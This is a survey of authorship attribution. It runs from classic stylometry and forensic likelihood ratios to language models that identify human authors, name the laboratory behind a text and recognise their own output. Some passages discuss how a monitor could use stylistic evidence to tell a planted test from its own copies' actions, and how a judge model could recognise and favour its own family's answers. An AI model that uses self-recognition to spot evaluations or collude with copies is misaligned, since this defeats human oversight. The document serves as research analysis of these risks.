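Mosteller and Wallace (1963) concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed essays. Most historians agree, though there is a case that many were joint work. Since nobody knows for certain who wrote the essays, the study can't show how often the method is right. It also had unusually good conditions, with only two candidates and plenty of known writing by both men in the same genre and from the same period.

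### Deciding whether two texts share an author

In authorship verification, a classifier's ability to separate two sets of texts almost perfectly is not evidence that they have different authors. Koppel and colleagues trained three classifiers to tell passages of Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The House of the Seven Gables* from his other works, from works by Herman Melville and from works by James Fenimore Cooper. All three were right more than 98% of the time, including the one that compared Hawthorne with Hawthorne. That one relied on a few words such as "he", which is more common in *The Scarlet Letter*, and "she", which is more common in *Gables*.

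Their solution, called unmasking, measures how quickly the classifier gets worse as it loses its most useful words. The classifier starts with the 250 most common words. The analyst removes the words that best separate the two books, retrains the classifier, and repeats. Accuracy should fall quickly if one person wrote both books, because the differences should be confined to a few words, and slowly if two people did. Koppel and colleagues report that unmasking distinguishes same-author from different-author pairs with more than 90% accuracy in several genres and languages, but only for long texts.

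*Determining if two documents are written by the same author* (Koppel and Winter, 2014) proposes the impostors method for short texts. The method repeatedly compares the first document with the second and with a set of texts by other people, the impostors, using a random subset of features each time. If the second document is consistently more similar to the first than any impostor is, the two are judged to have the same author. This turns a yes-or-no question into an attribution with many candidates, so the result depends on the choice of impostors. For example, if the two documents are angry letters and the impostors are recipes, the letters will match each other even if different people wrote them.

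Much of the evidence on verification comes from PAN, a series of competitions in which research teams test their methods on the same data. *Improving Authorship Verification using Linguistic Divergence* (2021) lists the sizes of the early test sets: 30 problems in 2013, 200 each of essays and novels in 2014, and 500 in 2015, when the known and unknown texts could differ in topic and genre. With only 30 problems, a method that is right 80% of the time in the long run could easily score between about 66% and 94%.

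The method in the same paper scores each pair of texts and compares the score with a threshold, and its accuracy depended on how that threshold was set. Accuracy was 73% on the 2014 essays and 61% on the novels when the threshold was the median score of the test problems. It was 70% on the essays and 65% on the novels when the threshold was the median score of the training problems. An investigator with a single pair of texts has no set of test problems to take a median from, so they have to choose a threshold in advance.

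The 2020 and 2021 competitions used fan fiction and treated each story's fictional world as its topic. In 2020 the test stories came from authors and fictional worlds that were also in the training data, while in 2021 both were new. *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups* (2021) reproduced this difference by splitting the 2020 data in several ways. Neural networks were considerably more accurate on familiar authors and topics, which suggests that they had partly learned those authors' styles rather than a general way to compare styles.

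The new topics in these tests may also overlap with the old ones. According to *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024), such tests assume that topics with different labels don't overlap. But stories from two different fictional worlds may both be about space battles. A method can then do well on a "new" topic with vocabulary it learned from an old one, and its score will overstate how well it copes with a real change of subject. Later competitions made the difference between texts larger. *AuthBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of authorship methods, describes the 2023 edition as "cross-discourse", meaning that the two texts could be of different kinds, such as an essay and an email.

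PAN also gives credit for admitting doubt. *Siamese Networks for Large-Scale Author Identification* (2019) lists four measures from the 2020 competition. AUC is the chance that a random same-author pair gets a higher score than a random different-author pair, so it needs no threshold. F1 combines precision and recall, and F0.5u puts more weight on correct same-author answers. The fourth, C@1, rewards methods that leave hard problems unanswered:

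$$C@1 = \frac{1}{n}\left(n_c + n_u \frac{n_c}{n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of problems, $n_c$ the number of correct answers and $n_u$ the number left unanswered. A method with 70 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 20 problems left unanswered scores 0.84. Answering those 20 by coin toss would give it about 80 correct answers and a score of 0.80.

### Likelihood ratios

A forensic scientist usually has only part of the evidence in a case. The text may fit the suspect's style, but whether the suspect wrote it also depends on who else could have, which is a matter for the court. Many forensic scientists therefore prefer a likelihood ratio to a verdict. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) gives its logarithm, and the ratio itself is

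$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid H_p)}{P(E \mid H_d)}$$

where $E$ is the evidence, $H_p$ is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect wrote the text, and $H_d$ is the defence's hypothesis that the suspect did not. A ratio of 100 means that the evidence is 100 times as probable if the suspect wrote the text. It does not mean that the odds are 100 to 1 that the suspect wrote it. To get those odds, we multiply the ratio by the odds before anyone looked at the style:

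$$\text{odds after} = LR \times \text{odds before}$$

The probability that a suspect wrote a text depends on how many other people could have written it, as well as on the stylistic evidence. Suppose the stylistic evidence has a likelihood ratio of 100, and the other evidence leaves ten equally likely writers, including the suspect. The stylistic evidence raises the odds that the suspect wrote the text from 1:9 to 100:9, which is a probability of 100/109, or about 92%. With a thousand equally likely writers, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of only about 9%, so the suspect probably didn't write it.

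### Calibration and $C_{llr}$

A likelihood ratio can also be wrong in a way that accuracy doesn't measure. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) makes this objection to accuracy, which only counts right and wrong verdicts and ignores how strong the evidence was supposed to be. The usual measure instead is the log-likelihood ratio cost, $C_{llr}$. The analyst runs the method on $N_s$ pairs of texts by the same author and $N_d$ pairs by different authors, and calculates

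$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s} \log_2\left(1 + \frac{1}{LR_i}\right) + \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d} \log_2\left(1 + LR_j\right)\right]$$

The first sum penalises low ratios for same-author pairs, and the second penalises high ratios for different-author pairs. Lower scores are better. A perfect method would approach 0, and a method that always gives an uninformative ratio of 1 scores 1.

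Suppose a method is right about 90% of same-author pairs and 90% of different-author pairs. It gives a ratio of 9 when it favours the same author and 1/9 otherwise. These values are correct because the method favours the same author nine times as often when the author really is the same (90% against 10%). Its $C_{llr}$ is 0.47. If it made the same decisions but gave ratios of 1,000 and 1/1,000, it would still be right 90% of the time, but its $C_{llr}$ would rise to 0.998, almost as bad as no information, because each mistake would come with much more confidence.

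$C_{llr}$ is the sum of a discrimination loss, which measures how well the method separates same-author pairs from different-author pairs, and a calibration loss, which measures how far its likelihood ratios are from the values they should have. In this example, the discrimination loss is 0.47 in both versions, while the calibration loss is 0 in the first and 0.53 in the second. An analyst can fix calibration without finding a better method by testing the current one on pairs with known authors and rescaling its output.

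According to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation*, no verification method yet gives well-calibrated likelihood ratios without a separate calibration model. That includes LUAR and STAR, two leading neural systems, whose similarity scores can only rank pairs of texts. Calibration texts should probably resemble those in the case, for the same reasons that accuracy drops when the topic or genre changes.

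### Use in court

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider, among other factors, the known or potential error rate of an expert's method. An authorship expert can't simply quote a published accuracy, because a result for 20 bloggers with hundreds of posts each doesn't give the error rate for a threatening note. Nerbonne wrote in 2007 that most authorship techniques were too uncertain for broad use in criminal or civil proceedings, although they could help solve crimes.

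Forensic linguists carried out authorship analyses at three stages of *HMA v Nikolaos Karvounakis*, a Scottish terrorism case, and the last stage led to a new variant of the impostors method. Cases like this often combine very short texts with comparison texts from another genre, and both conditions lower accuracy in experiments.

### Language models that name human authors

The methods described so far compare a text with samples by known candidates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, showed language models a single text and asked who wrote it, without providing samples or a list of candidates. The models had no tools or web access, so they could rely only on what they had learned in training.

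Their largest test used 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a major machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had been the conference's program co-chair and ran this test himself so that the others never saw the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%. These figures count names as correct even if the first name was abbreviated or a middle name was added or missing. With exact matching, Fable 5.2 was right 50.1% of the time.

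Fable 5.2 did better without any writing samples than Koppel and colleagues' simple matching did with 10,000 candidates and 2,000 words by each, but the tasks are hard to compare. An ICML review is obviously by a machine learning researcher, so the realistic candidates number in the thousands, and many of them have published a lot. On other texts, Fable 5.2 named at least one author of 46% of recent papers on language technology, and the writer of 32% of short stories and novel excerpts, 31% of Reddit comments and 21% of public peer reviews. The figure for peer reviews rises to 39% when reviews that a detector labelled as AI-written are excluded.

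The models mostly recognise people whose writing they have probably seen. Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, but 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, it correctly attributed 2% of comments by accounts with no posts in the same forum over the previous year, and 69% of comments by accounts with more than 500. More reasoning helped most with accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, where accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. For the most familiar accounts, accuracy stayed near 90%.

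Some of this accuracy comes from content rather than style. In a separate test with 34 papers, Opus 5.5 was asked only who works on each paper's topic, and it named an author of 12% of the papers from five keywords and 53% from the title and abstract. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named an author of 76%. The relative difference was much larger for public peer reviews, where it named the reviewer in 2% of cases from the title and abstract of the reviewed paper and 28% from the review itself. But a review contains opinions and references as well as style. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 80% of the public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, and 17% of the rest. Desai and colleagues couldn't run these checks on the ICML reviews without new ethics approval, so nobody knows how much of the 55% comes from style.

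The best models' reported confidence is also a fairly good guide to whether they are right. Across the public texts, Fable 5.2 was somewhat underconfident, with an average confidence of 17% and an accuracy of 27%. When it reported at least 25% confidence, which it did for a quarter of the texts, it was right 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more. Its low overall accuracy therefore understates the threat to anonymity, because someone using it can ignore its unsure answers, much as Koppel and colleagues used "Don't Know" answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by contrast, reported an average confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time.

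### How far AI rewriting protects a person

Desai and colleagues also had Gemini 4 Argon produce two rewrites of each text, meant to keep the meaning but make the author's style harder to identify. They then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the authors. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the two rewrites.

| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
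|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Public peer reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

Six people contributed the 398 private reviews in the first row for the study. This test did not include the ICML reviews. It also did not include Fable 5.2, the strongest model, so the protection against that model is unknown.

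Rewriting removed more than 60% of the correct answers for private reviews but only about 10% for papers when Opus 5.5 was the judge. One likely reason is that a paper contains much more content that points to its authors, such as the problem, the methods and the earlier work it builds on, and the rewriter was told to keep all of it. Rewriting also did little to hide well-known writers. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 32 of 34 stories by writers it rated very familiar, and still identified an average of 27.5 after rewriting.

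Writers who deliberately disguise their style might hide their identity better than a single automatic rewrite would, but models can also attribute text to the wrong person. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users given only their usernames and the names of the forums. For 74 of the 166 accounts that the model both knew and could identify from real comments, it then attributed at least one of two imitations to the imitated user. A confident answer from such a model is therefore weak evidence if someone had a reason to frame the person it names.

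### From human authors to language models

A developer who wants to know which model wrote a text has advantages that an investigator lacks. There are usually few candidates, and each can produce any amount of reference text. The developer can give all of them the same prompt, which removes the differences in topic and genre that make tests on people difficult. The developer can also easily generate thousands of texts like the one in question and calibrate the likelihood ratios on them.

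A monitor's starting odds may be very different from a court's. If a monitor knows that 95% of the actions it sees come from copies of itself, its starting odds are 19 to 1 that any given action came from a copy. Stylistic evidence that doubles those odds raises the probability only from 95% to 97%. To recognise a planted test written by another model, the monitor needs strong evidence that a copy didn't write it. A likelihood ratio of 1/100 would lower the probability to 16%, but a ratio of 1/2 would leave it at 90%.

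However, reference texts go out of date when new versions appear, as the results for ATLAS showed. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 almost always recognised the largest laboratories, but named the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. For three older models, it was right 64% of the time, presumably because it had seen far more of their output in training.

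Distillation is a harder problem, because it can give a model outside the list of candidates the style of one on it. Desai and colleagues compared models with Burrows's Delta, using 150 common words and 16 features such as punctuation and sentence length. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu, were closest to a Claude model in stories, news articles and op-eds. A likelihood ratio for Claude against GPT may therefore strongly favour Claude on a text that Kimi K3 wrote, even if the ratio is well calibrated for those two candidates.

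## Self-recognition: can a model tell its own text from others'?

Classifiers can usually tell which model wrote a text, but a model acting as a judge or monitor has only the text, its instructions and whatever it learned about its own writing in training. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own output from other text under these conditions. The term does not imply that the model has a sense of self.

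Researchers have used "self-recognition" to mean four things. In a pair test, the model sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the one it wrote. In a single-text test, it sees one answer and says whether it wrote it. In a third test, it names the company whose model wrote the text. Finally, researchers can look for an internal signal by checking whether the model's activations differ between reading its own text and reading other text.

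Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on another. A model can do well in pair tests by picking the better answer, if its own answers are usually better, and do badly on single texts because it tends not to claim any text as its own. It can name Anthropic as the source without connecting Anthropic to itself, and it can have an internal signal that never affects its output. Some internal signals of "self" also don't concern authorship. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that 13 of 25 open models internally distinguish a message in their own turn of a conversation from other messages. The researchers could put any text in that turn, so the signal reflects a text's position in the conversation rather than its author.

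### Separating recognition from a habit of saying no

Suppose a model sees 1,000 texts, of which it wrote 100. If it always answers "no, I didn't write this", it is right 90% of the time. A second model, which also wrote 100 of the texts it sees, says it wrote 60 of those and 45 of the other 900. It classifies 60 + 855 = 915 texts correctly, or 91.5%. Its accuracy is only 1.5 percentage points higher, although it recognises 60% of its own texts and the first model recognises none.

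Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates ability from habit. It assumes that each text gives the model some amount of evidence for "this is mine", and that the model says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. The measure of ability is d-prime, which *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, computes from two rates:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, the share of its own texts that the model labels as its own, and $F$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of other texts that it labels as its own. The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. The second model has a hit rate of 60/100 = 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 45/900 = 0.05, so its d-prime is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9. A model that labels texts at random has equal rates and a d-prime of 0, however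 many texts it labels as its own.

The second model has a strict threshold. If it kept the same ability but adopted a neutral threshold, it would claim about 83 of its own texts and 154 of the others, and its accuracy would fall to 83%. That is worse than always saying no, even though the model recognises more of its own texts than before. In a pair test it would be right about 91% of the time, because it would only have to compare two amounts of evidence and would need no threshold. (Both figures assume that the evidence follows normal curves of equal width.)

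Real models can have very strict thresholds for calling text AI-written. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages, but they labeled at most 7% and 14% of their own messages as AI, respectively. When Opus 4.6 also rated its confidence, however, it gave a random AI message a higher AI rating than a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. It could therefore tell the messages apart fairly well even though it called nearly all of them human. The test was hard because each message had only 25 words and the models had tried to sound like people in a group chat.

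### Security questions and the best answer

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) based its test on the security questions that banks ask customers. Each of ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, wrote questions designed to help it recognise its own answers. All ten models answered these questions without being told their purpose. Each model then had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The researchers varied the order of the answers and removed any that named a model or a company.

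Some models scored above chance, but others scored well below it. A model that couldn't recognise its own answers and guessed would score at chance, so the low scorers were choosing on some other basis. Weaker models kept picking stronger models' answers, while stronger models picked their own. The pattern stayed much the same when the prompt asked which answer the model preferred. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the models were choosing the answer they thought best, whoever wrote it. The strong models' above-chance scores are therefore also poor evidence of recognition.

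On a few questions, some models recognized their own answers with accuracy above 90%. The answers to these questions often had a stock opening, a refusal or unusual formatting. But no more than five of the models exceeded 70% accuracy on any one question, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

### A vector for "I wrote this"

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, studied one small chat model. In pair tests, the model could tell its own summaries and continuations from human ones on all four datasets. It could also usually tell them from other models' texts, but it relied partly on length. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model lost most of its ability to tell its own texts from those of other chat models.

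The single-text test compared the model's probability of answering "yes" after its own text with the probability after a human text, so a tendency to answer "no" could not affect the score. The model was right 57%, 61% and 66% of the time on three datasets, and no better than chance on the fourth. The highest score, 66%, corresponds to a d-prime of only about 0.6.

The base model, which has not been trained to be a chat assistant, scored at chance on all four. In the pair tests, its answers depended on the texts' length, but it attributed the longer texts to someone else when they were its own. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model learned to recognize its own writing during post-training, when it trained on responses in the style it was meant to adopt.

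They also found little sign that the chat model used perplexity. Its own texts had lower perplexity than the human ones on all four datasets, and on one dataset they did in 99% of pairs, so a model that relied on perplexity would have been almost perfect on that dataset. But perplexity had a correlation of at most 0.16 with the model's answers, and on most comparisons the model did worse than perplexity alone would have.

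To find out what the answers did depend on, they averaged the model's internal activations for texts it had correctly claimed as its own, and subtracted the average for texts it had correctly disclaimed. The result is a vector, a direction in the space of activations. Adding enough of it in the middle layers made the model claim every text in a test, and subtracting it made the model disclaim every text. Removing it cut the rate of claims from about 50% to under 30%. They also "coloured" individual texts by adding the vector only to those texts' tokens, which made the model more likely to claim them.

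These interventions show that the vector affects whether the model claims to have written a text, but those claims can be wrong. Cheerful, conversational texts activated the vector most, and unpleasant or technical texts activated it least. When the model claims a text, it may be recognizing little more than the typical style of a chat assistant.

A later experiment on a larger model supports the same conclusion. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B claimed its own one-sentence summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 and human ones with a probability near zero. However, it claimed summaries by its own base model with similar probability, which weakens the evidence that it recognised its own text. Its claims also depended on the role it had played while writing, with a probability of 0.89 for text it had written as a librarian and 0.05 for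 text it had written as a pirate. Predictability alone cannot explain these claims, because the model disclaimed famous passages it had memorised, such as lines from Shakespeare, even though they were highly predictable to it.

### Ten models near chance

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, October 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used two sets of 1,000 texts, one with texts of about 100 words and the other with texts of about 500. Each model had written 10% of the texts in each set, as in the worked example.

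When asked whether they had written a text, the models were right 82% of the time on short texts and 72% on long ones, below the 90% that Bai and colleagues emphasise they would have scored by always answering no. This shortfall proves little, because a model with a d-prime of 1.9 and a neutral threshold would also score below 90%. The F1 scores are better evidence. They were below 30% for every model, whereas the second model in the worked example would score 59% with its strict threshold and 49% with a neutral one. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never identified a text as their own, while GLM-4.5 did so for nearly half of the texts.

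The models then picked the author of each text from a list of all ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. On the long texts, they named GPT or Claude models 97.7% of the time, though those models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten ever named themselves. GPT-4.1 named itself for every text, so it was right about all of its own texts without distinguishing them from the others.

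The models' written reasoning suggests that the low scores reflect false beliefs and caution as well as an inability to read style. The models tended to credit good writing to GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini. In one case, GPT-5 rejected "gpt-5" as a real name, mistakenly reasoning that no such model was out yet. In another, it answered no to avoid claiming authorship without being certain. GLM-4.5, when asked who it was, said half the time that it was Claude.

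### Foreign edits and unstated signals

In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, also from 2025, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues tested whether a model could find the part of its own story that another model had edited. Across six models and 36,000 stories, the models consistently beat chance, but they did much better against some editors than others, and worse in long stories. A model can succeed at this task by noticing a change of style without knowing which style is its own. Even this ability would matter for safety methods in which a trusted model edits an untrusted model's output, because the untrusted model might notice the edits.

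In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) tested whether the activations of four small open models could be used to tell each model's own text from human text. Each model summarised news articles in one or two sentences, then read its own summaries and the human ones while the researchers recorded its activations. A simple classifier trained on these activations separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 98.6% even when the model saw a summary without the original prompt. Perplexity separated them almost as well when the prompt was included, but without the prompt it did no better than chance for the three Llama models.

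This signal is natural because nobody changed how the model wrote. In separate experiments, Ardoin and colleagues planted a signal by adding a random vector to a model's activations while it wrote. A classifier could then recover the signal from the text, and it told two copies of Llama 3.1 8B apart with an F1 score of 99%. A planted signal is a kind of watermark, so it provides no evidence that an unaltered model recognises itself. The natural signal may only distinguish AI writing from human writing, rather than one model from another, because the only other authors were people. In both cases, a trained classifier identified the text, not the model itself.

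G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found an unstated signal that does separate a model's own text from other models' text. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many tokens. Five open chat models each read answers by all five, and every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was missing in base models and in models with about 2 billion parameters, and it was largest in models with about 70 billion. In OLMo 3, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, the effect appeared after the model had trained on example responses, at first only for text in the assistant's turn.

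A model's answer about whether it wrote a text appears to depend on something other than how predictable the text is. G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B whether someone else had written the opening of its response. They could reverse its answer by replacing the stored activations for the user's question, which seem to hold what the model had planned to write. The answer did not change when they kept only the part of this replacement that tracks surprise and entropy, but it reversed when they kept only the rest. This may explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found that perplexity hardly affected their model's answers, even though models do react to how predictable a text is.

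*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also proposes that models recognise their output by checking it against their earlier intentions. A judge given a text in a new conversation has no such intentions stored, so it would probably have to rely on the text itself. In six open models, Laubrock found a similar gap between the information in the activations and the models' answers. Simple classifiers could tell from the activations whether a person or an AI wrote a text, but the models' own answers made little use of that information and were often reversed.

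### How the test format changes the result

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, suspected that earlier studies disagreed because they had asked models the question in different ways. They tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code, using both pairs and single texts. They presented the texts either as quotations in the user's message or as if they were the model's own earlier replies. On single texts, the model's own texts and the other texts each counted for half of the score, so a model that always answered no would score 50%.

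St. Amand and colleagues also measured the effect of quality, using ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Models were nearly perfect at picking out their own text when the other model was much weaker, but fell below chance when it was stronger, as Davidson and colleagues had also found. The gap in ratings explained between 23% and 34% of the variation in a model's accuracy. They then estimated how accurate each model would be against another with the same rating. The table gives these estimates in percent for four models without extended reasoning, and the average for all the models in each test.

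| Model | Pair, quoted | Single, quoted | Pair, as earlier replies | Single, as earlier reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2 | 61.5 | 79.2 | 54.4 |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4 | 51.4 | 71.9 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 60.1 | 52.4 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 51.5 | 49.9 | 50.2 | 49.7 |
| Average | 59.9 | 54.0 | 59.8 | 51.6 |

Some models therefore recognise their own text even when they cannot use quality as a clue, though most do so only weakly. The adjustment for quality is incomplete because ratings describe a model's answers in general, not the particular pair being compared. St. Amand and colleagues also did not control for length or correctness.

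Qwen's scores depend heavily on the format. By the theory above, 78% accuracy on pairs should go with about 71% on single texts if the threshold is neutral, but Qwen scored 51%. Seeing two texts side by side may help it notice what is distinctive about each, or it may give nearly the same answer to every text shown alone, which would put its score close to 50% even if it could tell the texts apart. A corrected score near 50% can mean either that a model has no ability or that its threshold is extreme, and d-prime or a ranking by confidence would help to tell which.

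*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4o's ability to detect its own text changed with the prompt's framing, the response's length and instructions about style.

### Naming the laboratory

Desai and colleagues, who ran the tests on human authors described in the previous section, also asked models to identify which model had written a text. Each of 34 models from 11 laboratories wrote 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 op-eds. Five models then read the texts and tried to name the developer, the model family (such as Claude Opus) and the exact version, without a list of candidates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

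| Model reading the text | Laboratory, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Laboratory, texts from the other eight | Laboratory, all texts | Family | Exact version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 59.9 | 41.0 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 49.7 | 31.6 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 44.8 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 22.6 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
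| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

The three strongest models almost never confuse Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with each other, but they rarely name the exact version and usually give an older model from the right laboratory. Fable 5.2 named the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Opus 5.5 got none of these right, but it named the exact version for about half of the texts by three models released before mid-2025. A laboratory's style seems to carry over from one version to the next. Opus 5.5 recognised texts by GPT-6.1 Sol as OpenAI's and texts by Gemini 4 Argon as Google's, although both models came out after it.

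The three strongest models also attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable 5.2, at least, had usually recognized earlier versions of Kimi, attributing 93% of texts by K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6 to Moonshot. Desai and colleagues note that, according to Anthropic, several Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and Zhipu, have distilled Claude. The models also attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax M3 to GPT. Elon Musk has testified that xAI, which makes Grok, partly distilled OpenAI's models.

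A model might also answer "Claude" because it does not know the real author and falls back on a familiar name. That probably happened with most of the other open models that the guessing models took for Claude, since their explanations mention few of Claude's usual traits. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the explanations mention the same dry wit that the guessing models find in Claude's own texts. The earlier comparison by Burrows's Delta, which cannot fall back on a familiar name, is consistent with this. Together these results make a real resemblance likely, but they cannot show how it arose.

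### Are the stated cues the ones the models use?

Desai and colleagues prompted each model to list its observations, with quotations, and to name the factor that decided its answer. The three strongest models gave similar descriptions of the big laboratories' writing styles. In these descriptions, GPT hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence and often uses aphorisms. It also uses curly quotation marks and leaves out the comma before the last item in a list. Claude treats opposing views charitably, ends quietly and puts spaces around its dashes. Gemini piles up adjectives and clichés, invents named sources for its news articles, and mixes curly and straight quotation marks.

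A model could pick a laboratory for reasons it cannot report and then list the traits it associates with that laboratory. Its explanations would look just as consistent, and agreement between models might only mean that they associate the same traits with each laboratory. These associations can be wrong. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 attributed a text to Claude partly because of the phrase "not merely", but the text was by Gemini, which used that phrase more than any other model.

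The best evidence of whether a cue affects a model's verdict comes from changing the cue and asking again. In a separate test of whether a text was by a person or an AI, Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. When Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, Opus 5.5 changed at most four of its verdicts on who wrote the prose and at most four on who had the ideas, no more than when it was given the same prompt twice. The dates it cited therefore had almost no effect on its answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its 190 verdicts on who had the ideas.

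GPT-6.1 Sol became more than 10 points more accurate at recognising human ideas in AI prose when it had to explain its answers, so writing out the evidence may help a model find the answer. But removing the features that models mention, such as spaced dashes and curly quotation marks, may not make recognition less accurate. A developer would have to remove them and run the test again to find out.

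### Why the results of 2025 and 2026 differ

Bai and colleagues found that models could hardly identify the source of a text, while a year later Desai and colleagues found near-perfect accuracy on three laboratories. The results conflict partly because the studies asked for different kinds of answer. Bai and colleagues asked for the exact version, which the models of 2026 also nearly always get wrong when the version is new. But this doesn't explain the whole gap. Even judged only on naming the right laboratory, the 2025 models could have been correct on at most about 42% of long texts, because 97.7% of their guesses went to GPT and Claude, which had written 40% of those texts.

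Newer models are better at telling AI text from human text. The clearest evidence is a test in which Desai and colleagues gave 72 models the same prompt, asking whether a person or an AI had supplied a text's ideas and whether a person or an AI had written its prose. GPT-4o (2024) got both right for 27% of the texts, GPT-5.2 (2025) for 59%, and the best model of late 2026 for 91%. General capability is not enough, however, to identify which laboratory's model wrote a text. GPT-6.1 Sol was about as good as Opus 5.5 at telling AI prose from human prose, but it named the right laboratory for only 59% of texts from the big three, because it mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic whatever the text.

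The prompts also differed in ways that probably favoured the later study. Desai and colleagues asked for quotations and reasoning but never asked a model whether it had written the text itself, so a model reluctant to claim authorship was not at a disadvantage. The 2025 study gave models a list of candidates, which normally makes attribution easier, but the list included version names that some models did not recognise or believe were real. It also gave them a reason to think about which models were the most advanced.

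The last difference is how much of each system's text a model saw in training. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31% of the good-quality web text from August 2026, and a model trained on such text will have seen a lot from the most popular systems. This would explain why models recognise text from the three largest laboratories and from older versions, but not from the newest ones. It also fits the poor results on the eight other laboratories, although distillation may account for some of those.

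I expect capability and exposure to matter most, but the two studies differ in too many ways to measure how much each contributes. Running both prompts on the same models and texts would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Is recognising the family enough?

To recognise a text as its own, a model that can name Anthropic as the source must also know that it is an Anthropic model and conclude that it wrote the text. Neither step looks difficult. When Bai and colleagues asked ten models who they were, nine named their own family every time. Desai and colleagues did not test whether models draw the conclusion unprompted.

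A biased judge usually only needs to recognise its own model family to pick out its own answer. If Claude, GPT and Gemini each give one answer, a Claude judge that can recognise Claude's writing knows which one to favour. It would need to tell versions of Claude apart only if several of the answers came from Claude models.

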